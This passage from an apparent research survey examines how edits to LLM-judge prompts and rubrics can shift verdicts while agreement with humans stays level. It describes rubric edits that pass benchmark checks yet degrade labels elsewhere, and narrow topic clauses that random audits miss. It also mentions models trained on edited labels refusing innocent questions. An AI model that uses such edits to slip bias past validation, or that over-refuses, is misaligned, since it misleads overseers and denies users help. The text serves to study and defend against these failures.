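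2. The response can be directional. A flip rate has no sign, so this takes a separate count of flips in each direction.
3. Validation reports an average over one sample, and the average can stay level while verdicts shift. Arithmetic can show that this is possible, but only real cases can show that it happens.
4. A reviewer may find the edit reasonable. To test this, someone has to show the edit to people who don't know its effect and ask whether they would accept it.
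5. So labels can be biased in one direction while agreement with humans stays high.

The earlier sections support the claim that edits to the prompt change verdicts, although rewording barely affected the strongest judge tested. There is less evidence about which way the verdicts move, and it comes mainly from prompts with safe-first wording, irrelevant metadata or examples mostly labelled "yes". As for reviewers, the annotators who certified the rewrites in the study by Weng and colleagues checked whether the meaning had changed. They were not deciding whether to adopt the new text.

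The premises also have to be true of the same edit, because an edit that looks reasonable may be harmless, and one that shifts many verdicts may look suspicious. The next section covers an experiment that tests the whole argument at once. This section is about how much we can rule out when the agreement figure doesn't change.

### Flips that cancel out

Suppose a judge matches the human label on 750 of 1,000 pairs of answers. After an edit to the rubric, the judge switches from the longer answer to the shorter one on 120 pairs. Of these switches, 60 turn a match into a mismatch and 60 turn a mismatch into a match, so agreement is still 75% even though 12% of the verdicts have changed.

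The table completes the example under the assumption that humans preferred the longer answer in 70% of pairs, roughly the rate Bellibatlu and colleagues found in the human votes behind their preference task.

| | Humans preferred longer (700 pairs) | Humans preferred shorter (300 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed, before the edit | 575 | 175 | 750 |
| Judge agreed, after the edit | 515 | 235 | 750 |
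| Judge chose shorter, before the edit | 125 | 175 | 300 |
| Judge chose shorter, after the edit | 185 | 235 | 420 |

Before the edit, the judge chose the shorter answer in 30% of pairs, the same rate as the humans. After the edit, it chose the shorter answer in 42%. Cohen's kappa doesn't reveal this shift away from the human rate, and in this example it rises from 0.40 to 0.47. It rises because the edited judge chooses the longer answer less often than the humans do, which lowers chance agreement from 0.58 to 0.53 while raw agreement stays at 75%.

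A developer can detect the shift in the validation data by comparing how often the judge and the humans chose the shorter answer. But they would only think to do this if they already suspected that length mattered, and an edit to the prompt could equally make the judge favour confident answers or answers with lists.

The gains and losses would be unlikely to cancel if the edit flipped verdicts at random. The judge matched the human verdict 75% of the time, so about 90 of 120 randomly flipped verdicts would have been matches. Agreement would have fallen to about 69%, giving the developer good reason to investigate. Agreement is therefore a reasonable check against edits that flip verdicts indiscriminately. For the flips to cancel, the judge must have matched the human verdict on about half of the pairs that flipped.

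That is plausible if most flips occur on close pairs, where the judge did little better than chance anyway. Yagubyan found that instability between runs was concentrated in a minority of questions, which is consistent with this explanation. But the judges that Weng and colleagues tested flipped about as often on clear items as on ambiguous ones. A good judge matches the human verdict more often on clear items, so a flip there is more likely to turn agreement into disagreement.

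In the exemplar test by Ahmad and colleagues, wrong acceptances rose while wrong rejections fell, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. But that judge made many errors, so there were more of one kind that the other could replace.

### The limit on hidden changes

How many verdicts can change without affecting agreement depends on the level of agreement. Let a be the share of matches before the edit, p the share of all items that go from match to mismatch, and q the share that go from mismatch to match. Then

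agreement after the edit = a − p + q

If agreement is unchanged, p and q must be equal. There are only a matches to lose, so p can't exceed a, and there are only 1 − a mismatches to correct, so q can't exceed 1 − a. Both therefore have to stay within the smaller of the two:

share of verdicts changed = p + q ≤ 2 × the smaller of a and 1 − a

If a judge agrees with human labels at the same rate a before and after a prompt change, the share of its verdicts that changed can be as high as 2(1 − a). This limit is 50% at an agreement of 0.75 and 10% at 0.95. The formula also holds with more than two possible verdicts, as long as a is at least 0.5.

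The limit is usually tighter when all the changed verdicts move in the same direction. In the example, each match the judge loses by switching to the shorter answer has to be offset by a match it gains on a pair where the humans preferred the shorter answer and the judge had chosen the longer one. There were 125 such pairs, so at most 250 verdicts, or 25%, could have moved toward shorter answers with agreement unchanged. A judge that starts out favouring longer answers makes more of these errors, so more of its verdicts can shift this way without changing agreement.

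High agreement with humans thus limits how much a change of prompt can alter the verdicts on the sample, but judges often can't reach it on subjective tasks. One of the best-known validation results comes from *MT-Bench*, a set of two-turn chats. *Testing the Testers* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (81%). Two prompts that each match the same human verdicts 80% of the time can still differ from each other on up to 40% of the sample.

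Even 95% agreement with humans may hide failures on important cases if those cases are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could replace people in checking BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. A panel of three models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, and the models caught only about 11% of those. A checker that almost always accepts the benchmark's intended answers will score well on agreement because most of those answers are right.

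The limit also applies only to the items in the sample. If a developer validates a judge on general chat and then uses it to label pairs about computer code, the chat results don't limit how many code verdicts the edit changed. A random sample of the pairs to be labelled is much better because its results apply to the full set within a margin of error, but it may contain few or no examples of an uncommon subject. A later section explains how this affects clauses that apply to only one topic.

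### Scores that rise together

Adding one point to every score a judge gives leaves its correlation with human scores unchanged, but it can change how many responses pass a fixed mark. Suppose a judge gives five responses 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and a response needs at least 4 to pass. Two of the five pass. If a more generous scale anchor raises every score by a point, the scores become 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and four pass.

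A uniform rise in scores doesn't change preference labels, since both responses in a pair gain the same amount. It matters when a result depends on a fixed threshold, such as when a developer keeps only responses that score at least 4 as training examples, or reports the share of responses rated safe.

Weng and colleagues found that rewriting a policy can change which items pass even when the scores remain highly correlated. They calculated a safety score for each item under the original and rewritten policies, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet between 2.9% and 7.4% of items switched between pass and fail, which the researchers consider enough to affect the outcome when two systems are close.

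These correlations compare the judge with itself, so they don't show how its agreement with people changed. Some of the crossings may be noise of the kind that identical reruns produce. The figures also don't show whether the crossings went mostly one way.

The simplest way to show a judge's average bias is to report the average of its score minus the human score, alongside the correlation. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports both for two small judges. Their correlations with human ratings were similar and low (0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B), but LLaMA scored responses 23.0 points higher than humans did on average, and Qwen 9.5 points higher. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would remove its average bias without changing its correlation.

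Within subgroups, the signed difference is also more useful than correlation. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three judges decided whether two database entries referred to the same thing. Their rank correlations with human scores were 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 on the pairs that did match, under prompts that exposed the entries' labels. People had scored all the matching pairs high, and a correlation is bound to be low when scores vary so little. The paper therefore treats the result as compatible with a biased judge but not as proof of one. *M-GATE* gives a similar warning about correlations within narrow bands of scores, and reports the signed difference separately for languages with more and less available text.

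### When more than one label is defensible

The examples so far assume that each item has one correct label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases where a single rater could reasonably accept more than one label because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. They call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater is sure of one label but the raters choose different ones.

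Most validation studies ask raters to choose one label. Guerdan and colleagues call this forced choice, and compare it with asking for every label the rater would accept, which they call a response set. Forced choice discards information. Suppose raters are deciding whether two comments are toxic:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept either | Accept only "not toxic" | Choose "toxic" if forced | Would accept "toxic" |
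|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 65% | 80% |
| Comment 2 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 65% | 65% |

The table assumes that raters who would accept either label pick "toxic" half the time. The forced choices are then identical, but a moderator who removes any comment that at least 75% of raters could call toxic would remove only the first comment. The researchers prove that forced choices can't recover the response sets unless raters have instructions for what to do when several labels fit.

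On such items, a prompt edit can shift verdicts in one direction with little effect on agreement. Suppose both answers are defensible in 40 pairs, and the human labels, which are nearly random, favour the shorter answer in 20 of them. A judge that chooses the shorter answer in a random half of the 40 will match about 20 labels. If an edit makes it choose the shorter answer every time, it will match exactly 20. About 20 verdicts have moved toward shorter answers, but agreement has hardly changed, and a reviewer who reads each verdict will find nothing wrong. The cancellation that looked like a coincidence in the earlier example is what we should expect here. Agreement would change noticeably only if the human labels on these pairs leaned toward longer or shorter answers, as they might if raters break ties by length.

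Judges differ in how they resolve cases where they would accept either label. For the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated the probability that a judge that had chosen the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the judge. The study didn't test edits to the rubric, but an edit could plausibly shift a judge's probability within the same range.

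In the final version of their paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues report that standard validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse, by their measure, than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo's fluency ratings were distributed most like the humans' by one common measure, but choosing it over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

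The weakness of these experiments is that the researchers collected only forced choices from people, not response sets. They calculated the results under a range of assumptions about which other labels those people would have accepted. The finding that judges differ is solid, since the judges answered in both formats, but the size of the loss depends partly on those assumptions.

The researchers recommend adding a "maybe" or "tie" option with clear instructions for using it. Where forced-choice ratings already exist, they suggest collecting both kinds of rating for a small subset, and about 100 items were enough in their tests. Neither step is needed to detect the shift in the 40 pairs above, because the share of pairs in which the judge picks the shorter option rises from half to all, even if every verdict is defensible.

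### Whether averages are enough to rank systems

Averaging a judge's scores over many responses can cancel out some of its errors on individual items, which helps when a leaderboard needs only averages. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and judge ratings of 300 responses from 25 models. For guardedness, the correlation was 0.60 on individual responses and 0.78 on the models' averages. For deference, it was only 0.14 on individual responses, and the judges remained a poor substitute for people even after averaging.

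Averaging can't remove a bias, but a ranking can survive one if the bias is the same for every system:

measured gap between A and B = true gap + (bias on A − bias on B)

Suppose humans would give system A an average of 3.8 and system B 3.6. If an edit makes the judge score long answers half a point lower, and all of A's answers are long and none of B's are, A falls to 3.3 while B stays at 3.6, so B now ranks above A.

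The reply therefore holds when there are enough items to average out the noise, the bias is about equal across the systems, and nobody uses the scores as absolute rates. Some developers check whether the bias is equal. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared the gap between judge and human scores for work that people produced with GPT models and with Claude models. A large overall gap would have been tolerable there if it had been the same for both families.

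*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies the same check to conditions in an experiment. The paper studies how models abandon answers when a user pushes back, and its judge agreed with a human annotator on 81.0% of 200 episodes. For each type of pushback, the paper counted the episodes in which only the judge thought the model had given in and subtracted those in which only the human did. The difference was +5 of 49 for simple pushback, +4 of 52 for emotional pushback and −4 for social pushback. The judge overcounts by a similar amount for simple and emotional pushback, so a comparison between those two is almost unaffected, but a comparison of either with social pushback could be off by about 16 to 18 percentage points. With counts this small, much of that gap may be due to chance.

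Preference labels don't meet these conditions as easily, because the two responses in a pair often differ in length or tone, and the judge's bias then rarely affects both equally. Training also changes the model in response to the labels, whereas a leaderboard compares systems that already exist. If the labels favour shorter answers even slightly more than people do, the model can learn to write shorter answers, and its later versions will then differ from earlier ones in length, which is what the judge is biased about.

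## Rubric edits that pass a benchmark and shift preferences elsewhere

Developers often validate a judge on one dataset and use it on another, such as checking a rubric against a public benchmark and then using it to label conversations from their own product. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an edited rubric can pass the check and still produce worse labels afterwards. Their experiment bears on every premise of the previous section's argument, because the same edit has to change verdicts, pass validation and look reasonable.

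### What counts as drift

Ding and colleagues call the effect rubric-induced preference drift. They compare an original rubric with an edited one on a benchmark and on a second dataset, the target domain. Agreement here means agreement with each dataset's own preference labels. Drift occurs if two conditions hold:

- on the benchmark, agreement falls by no more than a small tolerance ε
- on the target, agreement falls by more than a margin τ

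Suppose a developer accepts an edit if it lowers benchmark agreement by no more than 0.01, and counts an accepted edit as drift if it lowers target agreement by more than 0.03. An edit that moves benchmark agreement from 0.70 to 0.695 and target agreement from 0.65 to 0.60 is drift. An edit that lowers both by 0.05 isn't, because the developer would have rejected it at validation.

The researchers describe drift as directional, meaning that verdicts move away from the reference labels. This is a weaker finding than a shift toward one kind of response, such as shorter answers. The lowest target agreement in the study is 0.512, close to the 0.50 expected from random guessing. A judge that had reversed its preferences on the target would score well below 0.50. Scores just above 0.50 could mean that the judge now decides by some feature unrelated to what people preferred, or that it has become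 erratic.

### How far agreement fell

The two helpfulness settings use UltraFeedback as the benchmark. Their targets are real-world and creative-writing questions from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The two harmlessness settings combine PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB and Anthropic's hh-rlhf, three datasets of paired responses. Each figure below comes from 1,000 test pairs not used to choose the rubric.

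The main judge was Qwen3-14B, with reasoning turned off and temperature at zero. Ding and colleagues then gave the edited rubrics, unchanged, to two other judges. The arrows show agreement under the original and the edited rubric.

| Benchmark and target | Judge | Benchmark agreement | Target agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, real-world questions | Qwen3-14B | 0.728 → 0.732 | 0.619 → 0.524 |
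| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.702 → 0.691 | 0.635 → 0.583 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.734 → 0.719 | 0.611 → 0.541 |
| UltraFeedback, creative writing | Qwen3-14B | 0.728 → 0.721 | 0.591 → 0.545 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.703 → 0.710 | 0.601 → 0.580 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.734 → 0.735 | 0.596 → 0.547 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB | Qwen3-14B | 0.686 → 0.706 | 0.826 → 0.547 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.597 → 0.682 | 0.822 → 0.605 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.678 → 0.689 | 0.731 → 0.543 |
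| hh-rlhf, PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen3-14B | 0.674 → 0.691 | 0.698 → 0.627 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 0.638 → 0.701 | 0.626 → 0.594 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.712 → 0.707 | 0.669 → 0.630 |

Target agreement fell in all 12 rows. With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Some of the smaller losses could therefore be chance, but the losses of 9.5 and 27.9 points are too large for that. Benchmark agreement fell in four rows, by 1.5 points at most. A developer who accepted no benchmark loss would have rejected those four, although few developers could tell a drop that small from noise.

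The 27.9-point loss is exceptional. Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B in three further settings, where the target losses were 3.9, 3.2 and 1.6 points. The median loss over all seven settings is 4.6 points. The smallest loss came when RMB was the benchmark and PKU-SafeRLHF the target, so the size of the loss depends heavily on which dataset is used to check the edits.

The helpfulness settings are also weaker evidence about human validation than they look. The study describes all its datasets as human preferences, but *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) describes the original UltraFeedback labels as the preferences of a single model, GPT-4. An edited rubric that passes on UltraFeedback has therefore kept its agreement with GPT-4. The setting validated on hh-rlhf avoids this problem because people labelled that dataset,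 and Qwen3-14B lost 7.1 points in that setting.

### Whether this is noise, overfitting or obedience

Random sensitivity to wording would produce a different pattern. It would flip verdicts on the benchmark too, which usually lowers agreement, and it would be unlikely to make three different models worse on the same dataset under the same text.

A better explanation is that the judges correctly followed the edited rubrics. Ding and colleagues call the edits "criterion-preserving", and the edits do keep broad criteria such as accuracy, but they change how much each criterion matters. In one example, the question is "Do you cheat when playing games?" Under the original rubric, the judge preferred an answer that explained why cheating is unfair, which matched the dataset's label. Under the edited rubric, it preferred a bare denial because that engaged less with the premise. The helpfulness example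 shows a similar shift toward brevity. Someone who applied both rubrics correctly could reach different verdicts on these pairs, so the edits do not preserve meaning in the sense used for the rewording tests. This kind of drift could therefore affect even a judge whose verdicts never change under rewording.

Overfitting is harder to separate from drift. A developer who keeps adjusting a rubric to suit one benchmark may end up with criteria that work only there, and agreement elsewhere may fall as a side effect. Ding and colleagues argue that drift is different because the edits steer verdicts on the target. But their formal definition doesn't mention intent, so an overfitted rubric also counts as drift if agreement on the target falls far enough.

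As a control, the study includes a rubric tuned to the benchmark alone. Any target loss under that rubric would be a side effect of tuning, and any further loss under the other edited rubrics would come from aiming at the target. The comparison separates these two effects only if the researchers ignored the target when they picked the control rubric, and their description is ambiguous on this point. According to one passage, they excluded target data from the control's search, but according to another, they chose every method's final rubric using both datasets.

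### How often ordinary revision would do this

Ding and colleagues selected the edited rubrics for lowering agreement on the target. The losses also appeared on separate test pairs, which shows that they were not due to chance. However, because the rubrics were chosen for their bad effect, the results are weak evidence of how often a well-meaning developer would write one like them.

The researchers also tested rubric variants written without feedback on performance, and they offer the result as evidence that drift can arise without deliberate optimisation. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the chosen variants lowered agreement on the four targets by 2.1 to 4.7 points, while benchmark agreement rose slightly each time. But the researchers had again picked variants with low target agreement. With the other two judges, target agreement rose in three of eight cases. The result suggests that harmful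 rubrics aren't so rare that only a determined search could find them, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Researchers could estimate the rate by collecting revisions that developers had accepted on benchmark agreement alone and testing each on a second dataset.

The team repeated the main experiment with rubrics selected on another judge, Gemma-3-12B. Target agreement again fell in all 12 combinations of judge and setting, by 1.1 to 21.0 points. Ding and colleagues call the harmlessness results mixed because they judged them by the gap between benchmark and target agreement. That gap can shrink while the judge gets worse, if target agreement starts above benchmark agreement and falls toward it. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports the same effect and the same maximum loss. It appears to be the same study under another title,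 so it should not count as an independent replication.

### Whether a reviewer would accept the edits

Ding and colleagues ran a blind comparison to test whether the edited rubrics looked worse than the originals. In each of four settings, an independent language model compared the two rubrics 30 times, in random order, and chose the one it judged better. It chose the edited rubric every time.

This is weak evidence that a reviewer would find the edits reasonable. The rater was a model, and 30 runs on the same two texts don't amount to 30 independent opinions. The model may simply have preferred the more detailed text, since the original helpfulness rubric is a single paragraph, while the edited ones have headings, criteria and a procedure. The edited helpfulness rubrics from every method in the study, including the variants written without feedback, won all their comparisons, so the test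 hardly distinguishes one rewrite from another.

Reviewers' judgement of an edit also depends on what they are asked. A reviewer who thinks a new rubric is clearer might still object on learning that it favours shorter answers. A better test would show people the edit, ask whether they would approve it for a stated purpose, and ask what they expect it to change.

### What models learned from the labels

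Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs from each dataset under the original rubric and again under the edited one. They then trained two copies of the same model with direct preference optimisation, one on each set of labels. For every test prompt, each trained model wrote four responses, a reward model picked the best of each four, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the two selected responses. The table shows how often it preferred the model trained under the edited rubric, for models with about eight billion parameters. A rate of 50% would mean the edit made no difference.

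| Training pairs | Test prompts | Helpfulness (real-world setting) | Harmlessness (hh-rlhf setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

Most surprisingly, the models trained only on benchmark pairs did worse on benchmark prompts, even though the judge's agreement on those pairs had not fallen. Ding and colleagues attribute this to validation using a fixed set of responses, while training changes what the model writes. Verdict flips that cancel out could also contribute, because training can pick up a consistent preference that leaves agreement unchanged.

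In the study's examples, a model trained under the edited helpfulness rubric gave a one-word answer where a short explanation would have served the user better, and a model trained under the edited harmlessness rubric refused innocent questions.

The win rates call for some caution. On helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 compared the models using a prompt almost identical to the original rubric, which favors the model trained under that rubric. The comparison shows that the rubric's priorities carried over to the trained model, but it is weaker evidence that people would have liked the other model's answers less. The reward models provide a useful check because they don't use a rubric, and they typically gave win rates of around 40% too. No human raters compared the trained models.

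### Exemplars and a second benchmark

The researchers tried to repair the edited rubrics by adding two or four exemplars, none from the target, that showed the preferences intended under the original rubric. The best result was for Gemma-3-27B on RMB, where four exemplars raised agreement from 0.605 to 0.678, about a third of the way back to the original 0.822. Qwen3-14B recovered less than three points on RMB. On real-world questions, two exemplars lowered Gemma-3-27B's agreement from 0.583 to 0.512.

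Requiring rubrics to pass a second benchmark helped in some settings. It cut Qwen3-14B's loss on real-world questions from 9.5 points to 4.3, but did not reduce the loss in the worst harmlessness setting. There, the selected rubric still lost 27.9 points on RMB, although agreement on the second benchmark, a set of safety comparisons, rose from 0.869 to 0.892.

That case is harder to dismiss than the study's other results. Those rubrics passed with agreement of around 0.7, which leaves room for many hidden changes. Here the judge matched nearly nine in ten labels on the second benchmark but little more than half on the target. A high score on one dataset therefore doesn't rule out a problem that shows up only on pairs in another.

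### Why a panel of judges doesn't fix a shared rubric

Ding and colleagues also had Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 vote under the same edited rubric. The majority vote scored 0.1 to 3.7 points higher than Qwen3-14B alone on the four targets, but it never beat the best of its three members. On real-world questions, the vote scored 0.561, while Gemma-3-27B alone scored 0.583.

A majority vote helps when each judge is right well over half the time and the judges make different mistakes. The edited rubric made the three judges less accurate on real-world questions, where they agreed with the labels on only 52% to 58% of pairs. Even if their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have matched the labels on only about 57% of pairs.

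The second condition often fails under ordinary rubrics. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often judges are wrong on the same pairs. Their main panel used five small open models, each with two prompt formats, for a total of ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. Under the formula introduced earlier for repeated runs, ten such judges provide 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, effective votes.

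Stronger judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the datasets in the drift study, the correlation was 0.60 and average accuracy was only 71%. Some pairs being hard for all judges, as measured by the small models' errors, explained little of the overlap in their errors.

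Mixing strong and weak judges gives more independent votes but not always better verdicts. On RewardBench, a panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a low average correlation can be misleading, because if errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation may fall while majority verdicts get worse.

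Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families, which were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The judges decided how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. When all nine judges agreed, they differed from the majority human label 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

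Comparing a panel with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which judge is best. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes still recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

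Yang and colleagues likewise found that judges from different model families did not make independent errors when they shared a prompt. Varying the prompt may not be enough either. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that judges with the same prompt format were no more correlated than judges with different formats. Those formats differed in how the judge reported its preference, but both asked about overall quality. Giving judges different criteria might do more, since a clause that favours brevity would then affect only some of them.

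Sprejer and colleagues tested a panel of this kind, in which ten judges each scored a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They trained a small model to predict overall preference from the ten scores. It explained about 58% of the variation in preferences, compared with 50% for a plain average, and held up better when they distorted some of the judges' scores to imitate a changed rubric. But the preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters. The rubrics in the drift study changed which response won, whereas the simulated distortions only made scores higher, lower or more bunched together. These distortions left the order of the responses intact, so a trained model can learn to undo them.

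## Rubric clauses that apply to one topic only

In the drift experiment, an edited rubric passed on one dataset but failed on another, so testing it on the second dataset would have revealed the problem. A clause about a single topic is harder to catch because it may affect only a tiny share of the pairs in every dataset the developer has.

A topic-conditional clause is a rubric sentence that applies only to items about a stated subject, such as "If the question is about a medication dose, prefer the response that tells the user to check with a pharmacist." "Prefer the more cautious response" is instead a general reweighting, because it gives caution more weight in every comparison. It would also flip verdicts on pairs about tax or travel, so many of the flips would appear in an ordinary sample.

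Many single-topic clauses are legitimate. *J-Zero* (2026), a paper on models that generate their own training data, includes a judge prompt that sorts questions into types such as maths, code and advice, and gives each type its own criteria. For maths, the correct final answer matters most, while for advice, specific guidance is preferred to generic text. Bagaria and colleagues show a much narrower criterion for a conversation about blood pressure, which requires the response to name a standard second-line class of drug and a starting dose that matches the guidelines.

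### Whether the stated reason covers the effect

A clause added for a good reason can still change verdicts that the reason doesn't justify changing. A developer can check for this by looking at the pairs of responses where the clause changes the winner and asking whether the reason supports each change. The three clauses below are invented examples that all look harmless.

The medication clause above is there because a wrong dose can hurt someone. When both responses give the right dose and only one suggests checking it, that reason justifies favoring the one that does. But the clause could also make a wrong dose with that suggestion beat a correct dose without it, which defeats the clause's purpose. The developer could fix this by applying the clause only when the responses are equally accurate.

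Suppose the rubric has another clause, "If the question asks for a recipe, prefer the response in metric units", because the product's users live in countries that use them. That reason justifies the preference as long as the labels are used to train a model for those users. It no longer applies if another team reuses the labels for a model with American users, even though the rubric is the same.

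The hardest case is the clause "If the question is about coffee, prefer the response that mentions caffeine's effect on sleep." Its stated reason is that users should know about caffeine, and each verdict it flips looks defensible by itself. But tea also contains caffeine, and the clause doesn't mention tea. A model trained on these labels might warn people about coffee and not about tea, though the stated reason gives no grounds for treating them differently. An auditor would have to compare the two topics to find this bias.

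### Why a random sample misses a rare topic

Suppose a developer labels 100,000 pairs, 1% of them about medication doses, and the medication clause flips the verdict on 40% of those. That changes 400 labels. If the more cautious response won half of the 1,000 medication pairs without the clause, and every flip favors it, it now wins 900.

A random validation sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about ten medication pairs and four flips. Even if all four turned a match with the human label into a mismatch, agreement would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. With agreement at 75%, the standard error is

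√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

The largest change to expect is therefore less than a third of the standard error. The developer would need about 45,000 human-labelled pairs to shrink the 95% margin of error to 0.4 points.

A sample of 100 pairs about medication doses would contain about 40 flips, which could change agreement by as much as 40 points, against a standard error of 4.3 points. This sample takes a tenth of the labelling work of the random sample, but the auditor has to know which topic to look at.

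### Running both rubrics on the same pairs

An auditor who doesn't know the topic could run the old and new rubrics on the same 1,000 pairs and count the verdicts that change. This needs no human labels, and using the same pairs avoids sampling error between the two runs. If the judge always gave the same verdict when rerun with the same rubric, the only changes would be the four that the clause caused, all about medication.

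Real judges also flip on identical reruns. Weng and colleagues measured rates of 0.7% to 6.8%, which would add between 7 and 68 flips to the four. Those judges were labelling content safe or unsafe, and preference verdicts can be noisier. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and maths prompts at temperature zero. Rerunning the default judge prompt changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts, while the total score moved by about one point out of 100. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, the outcome changed on 2.0% to 7.0% of prompts.

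Sorting the flips by topic helps if the noise is low. Suppose the 1,000 pairs cover 100 topics with ten pairs each, and random flips are equally likely to fall in any topic. We expect the medication clause to cause four flips in its topic. The table shows how often noise alone would produce at least that many in a topic.

| Flip rate on identical reruns | Random flips in 1,000 pairs | Chance of four or more in one topic | Topics out of 100 expected to reach four |
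|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 7 | Less than one in a million | Practically none |
| 6.8% | 68 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 21.2% | 212 | 14% | 14 |

At 0.7%, four flips about medication would be a clear signal. At 6.8%, they would still deserve attention, but more than a quarter of such audits would produce at least one false alarm. At 21.2%, about 14 other topics would be flagged too, so medication would not stand out. Noise is also uneven: in Yorke's data, reruns changed 43% of the outcomes that a separate run had scored as ties, but about 5% of those with the widest margins. Topics with many close pairs would therefore produce more false alarms than the table suggests.

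### Tests of topic-specific instructions

Lail and Markham (2026) ran the closest direct experiment in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge scored every response from 1 to 10 and was right if only the correct response got the highest score. They started with a prompt listing general qualities and added one sentence specific to the question's category. For maths, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate answer.

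With GPT-5.4 as the judge, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7%. Most of the gain came from maths, where accuracy rose 12.0 points, and safety, where it rose 3.3 points. Changes in the other three categories were within the margin of error. One sentence can therefore change many verdicts in one category with little effect on overall accuracy. Maths made up about a tenth of the questions, so its 12-point gain added only about 1.3 points to the total.

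These sentences described what the benchmark already rewards, so the experiment measured an improvement and can't show how readily a judge would follow a biasing clause. Each prompt also included only the sentence for the relevant category. A shared rubric would include every clause in every prompt, and the judge would have to identify which ones applied.

Topic-specific wording can also have opposite effects on different datasets. *CARE* (2026), a paper on checking medical summaries, compared generic judge prompts with ones written for each of five datasets. The specific prompts lowered the share of content flagged as omitted from 26.4% to 21.7% on one dataset and from 72.2% to 65.4% on another. They raised it from 29.3% to 33.0% on a third and had little effect on the other two. The error rate the system is designed to control stayed within its limit under both kinds of prompt, so a developer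 who monitored only that rate would have missed these changes.

### Whether a clause stays within its topic

The arithmetic above assumes that the clause doesn't change verdicts on other topics. If the medication clause also flipped 0.5% of the other 99,000 pairs, perhaps because it made the judge more cautious about health in general, 495 more labels would change. Most of the damage would then be outside the topic, where a sample of medication pairs wouldn't reveal it.

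Yorke found a hint of such spillover. One version of the judge prompt described the task as coding assistance, which was true of 253 prompts but not of the other 247, which were about maths. The share of prompts with changed outcomes was 3.8 percentage points higher under this version than under reruns, mainly because of the maths prompts. The effect is small and could be zero if only the default prompt's reruns serve as the baseline. The description was also false for the maths prompts, whereas a clause beginning "If the question is about code" would not apply to them.

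There is better evidence that adding criteria can alter verdicts on the existing ones. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on the same criterion judged alone and alongside up to nine others. On HealthBench, 11% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed, although at least 98% of its verdicts stayed the same on reruns. However, the added criteria all concerned the same conversation, and a clause about an unrelated subject may affect verdicts less.

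### How few biased labels can change a model

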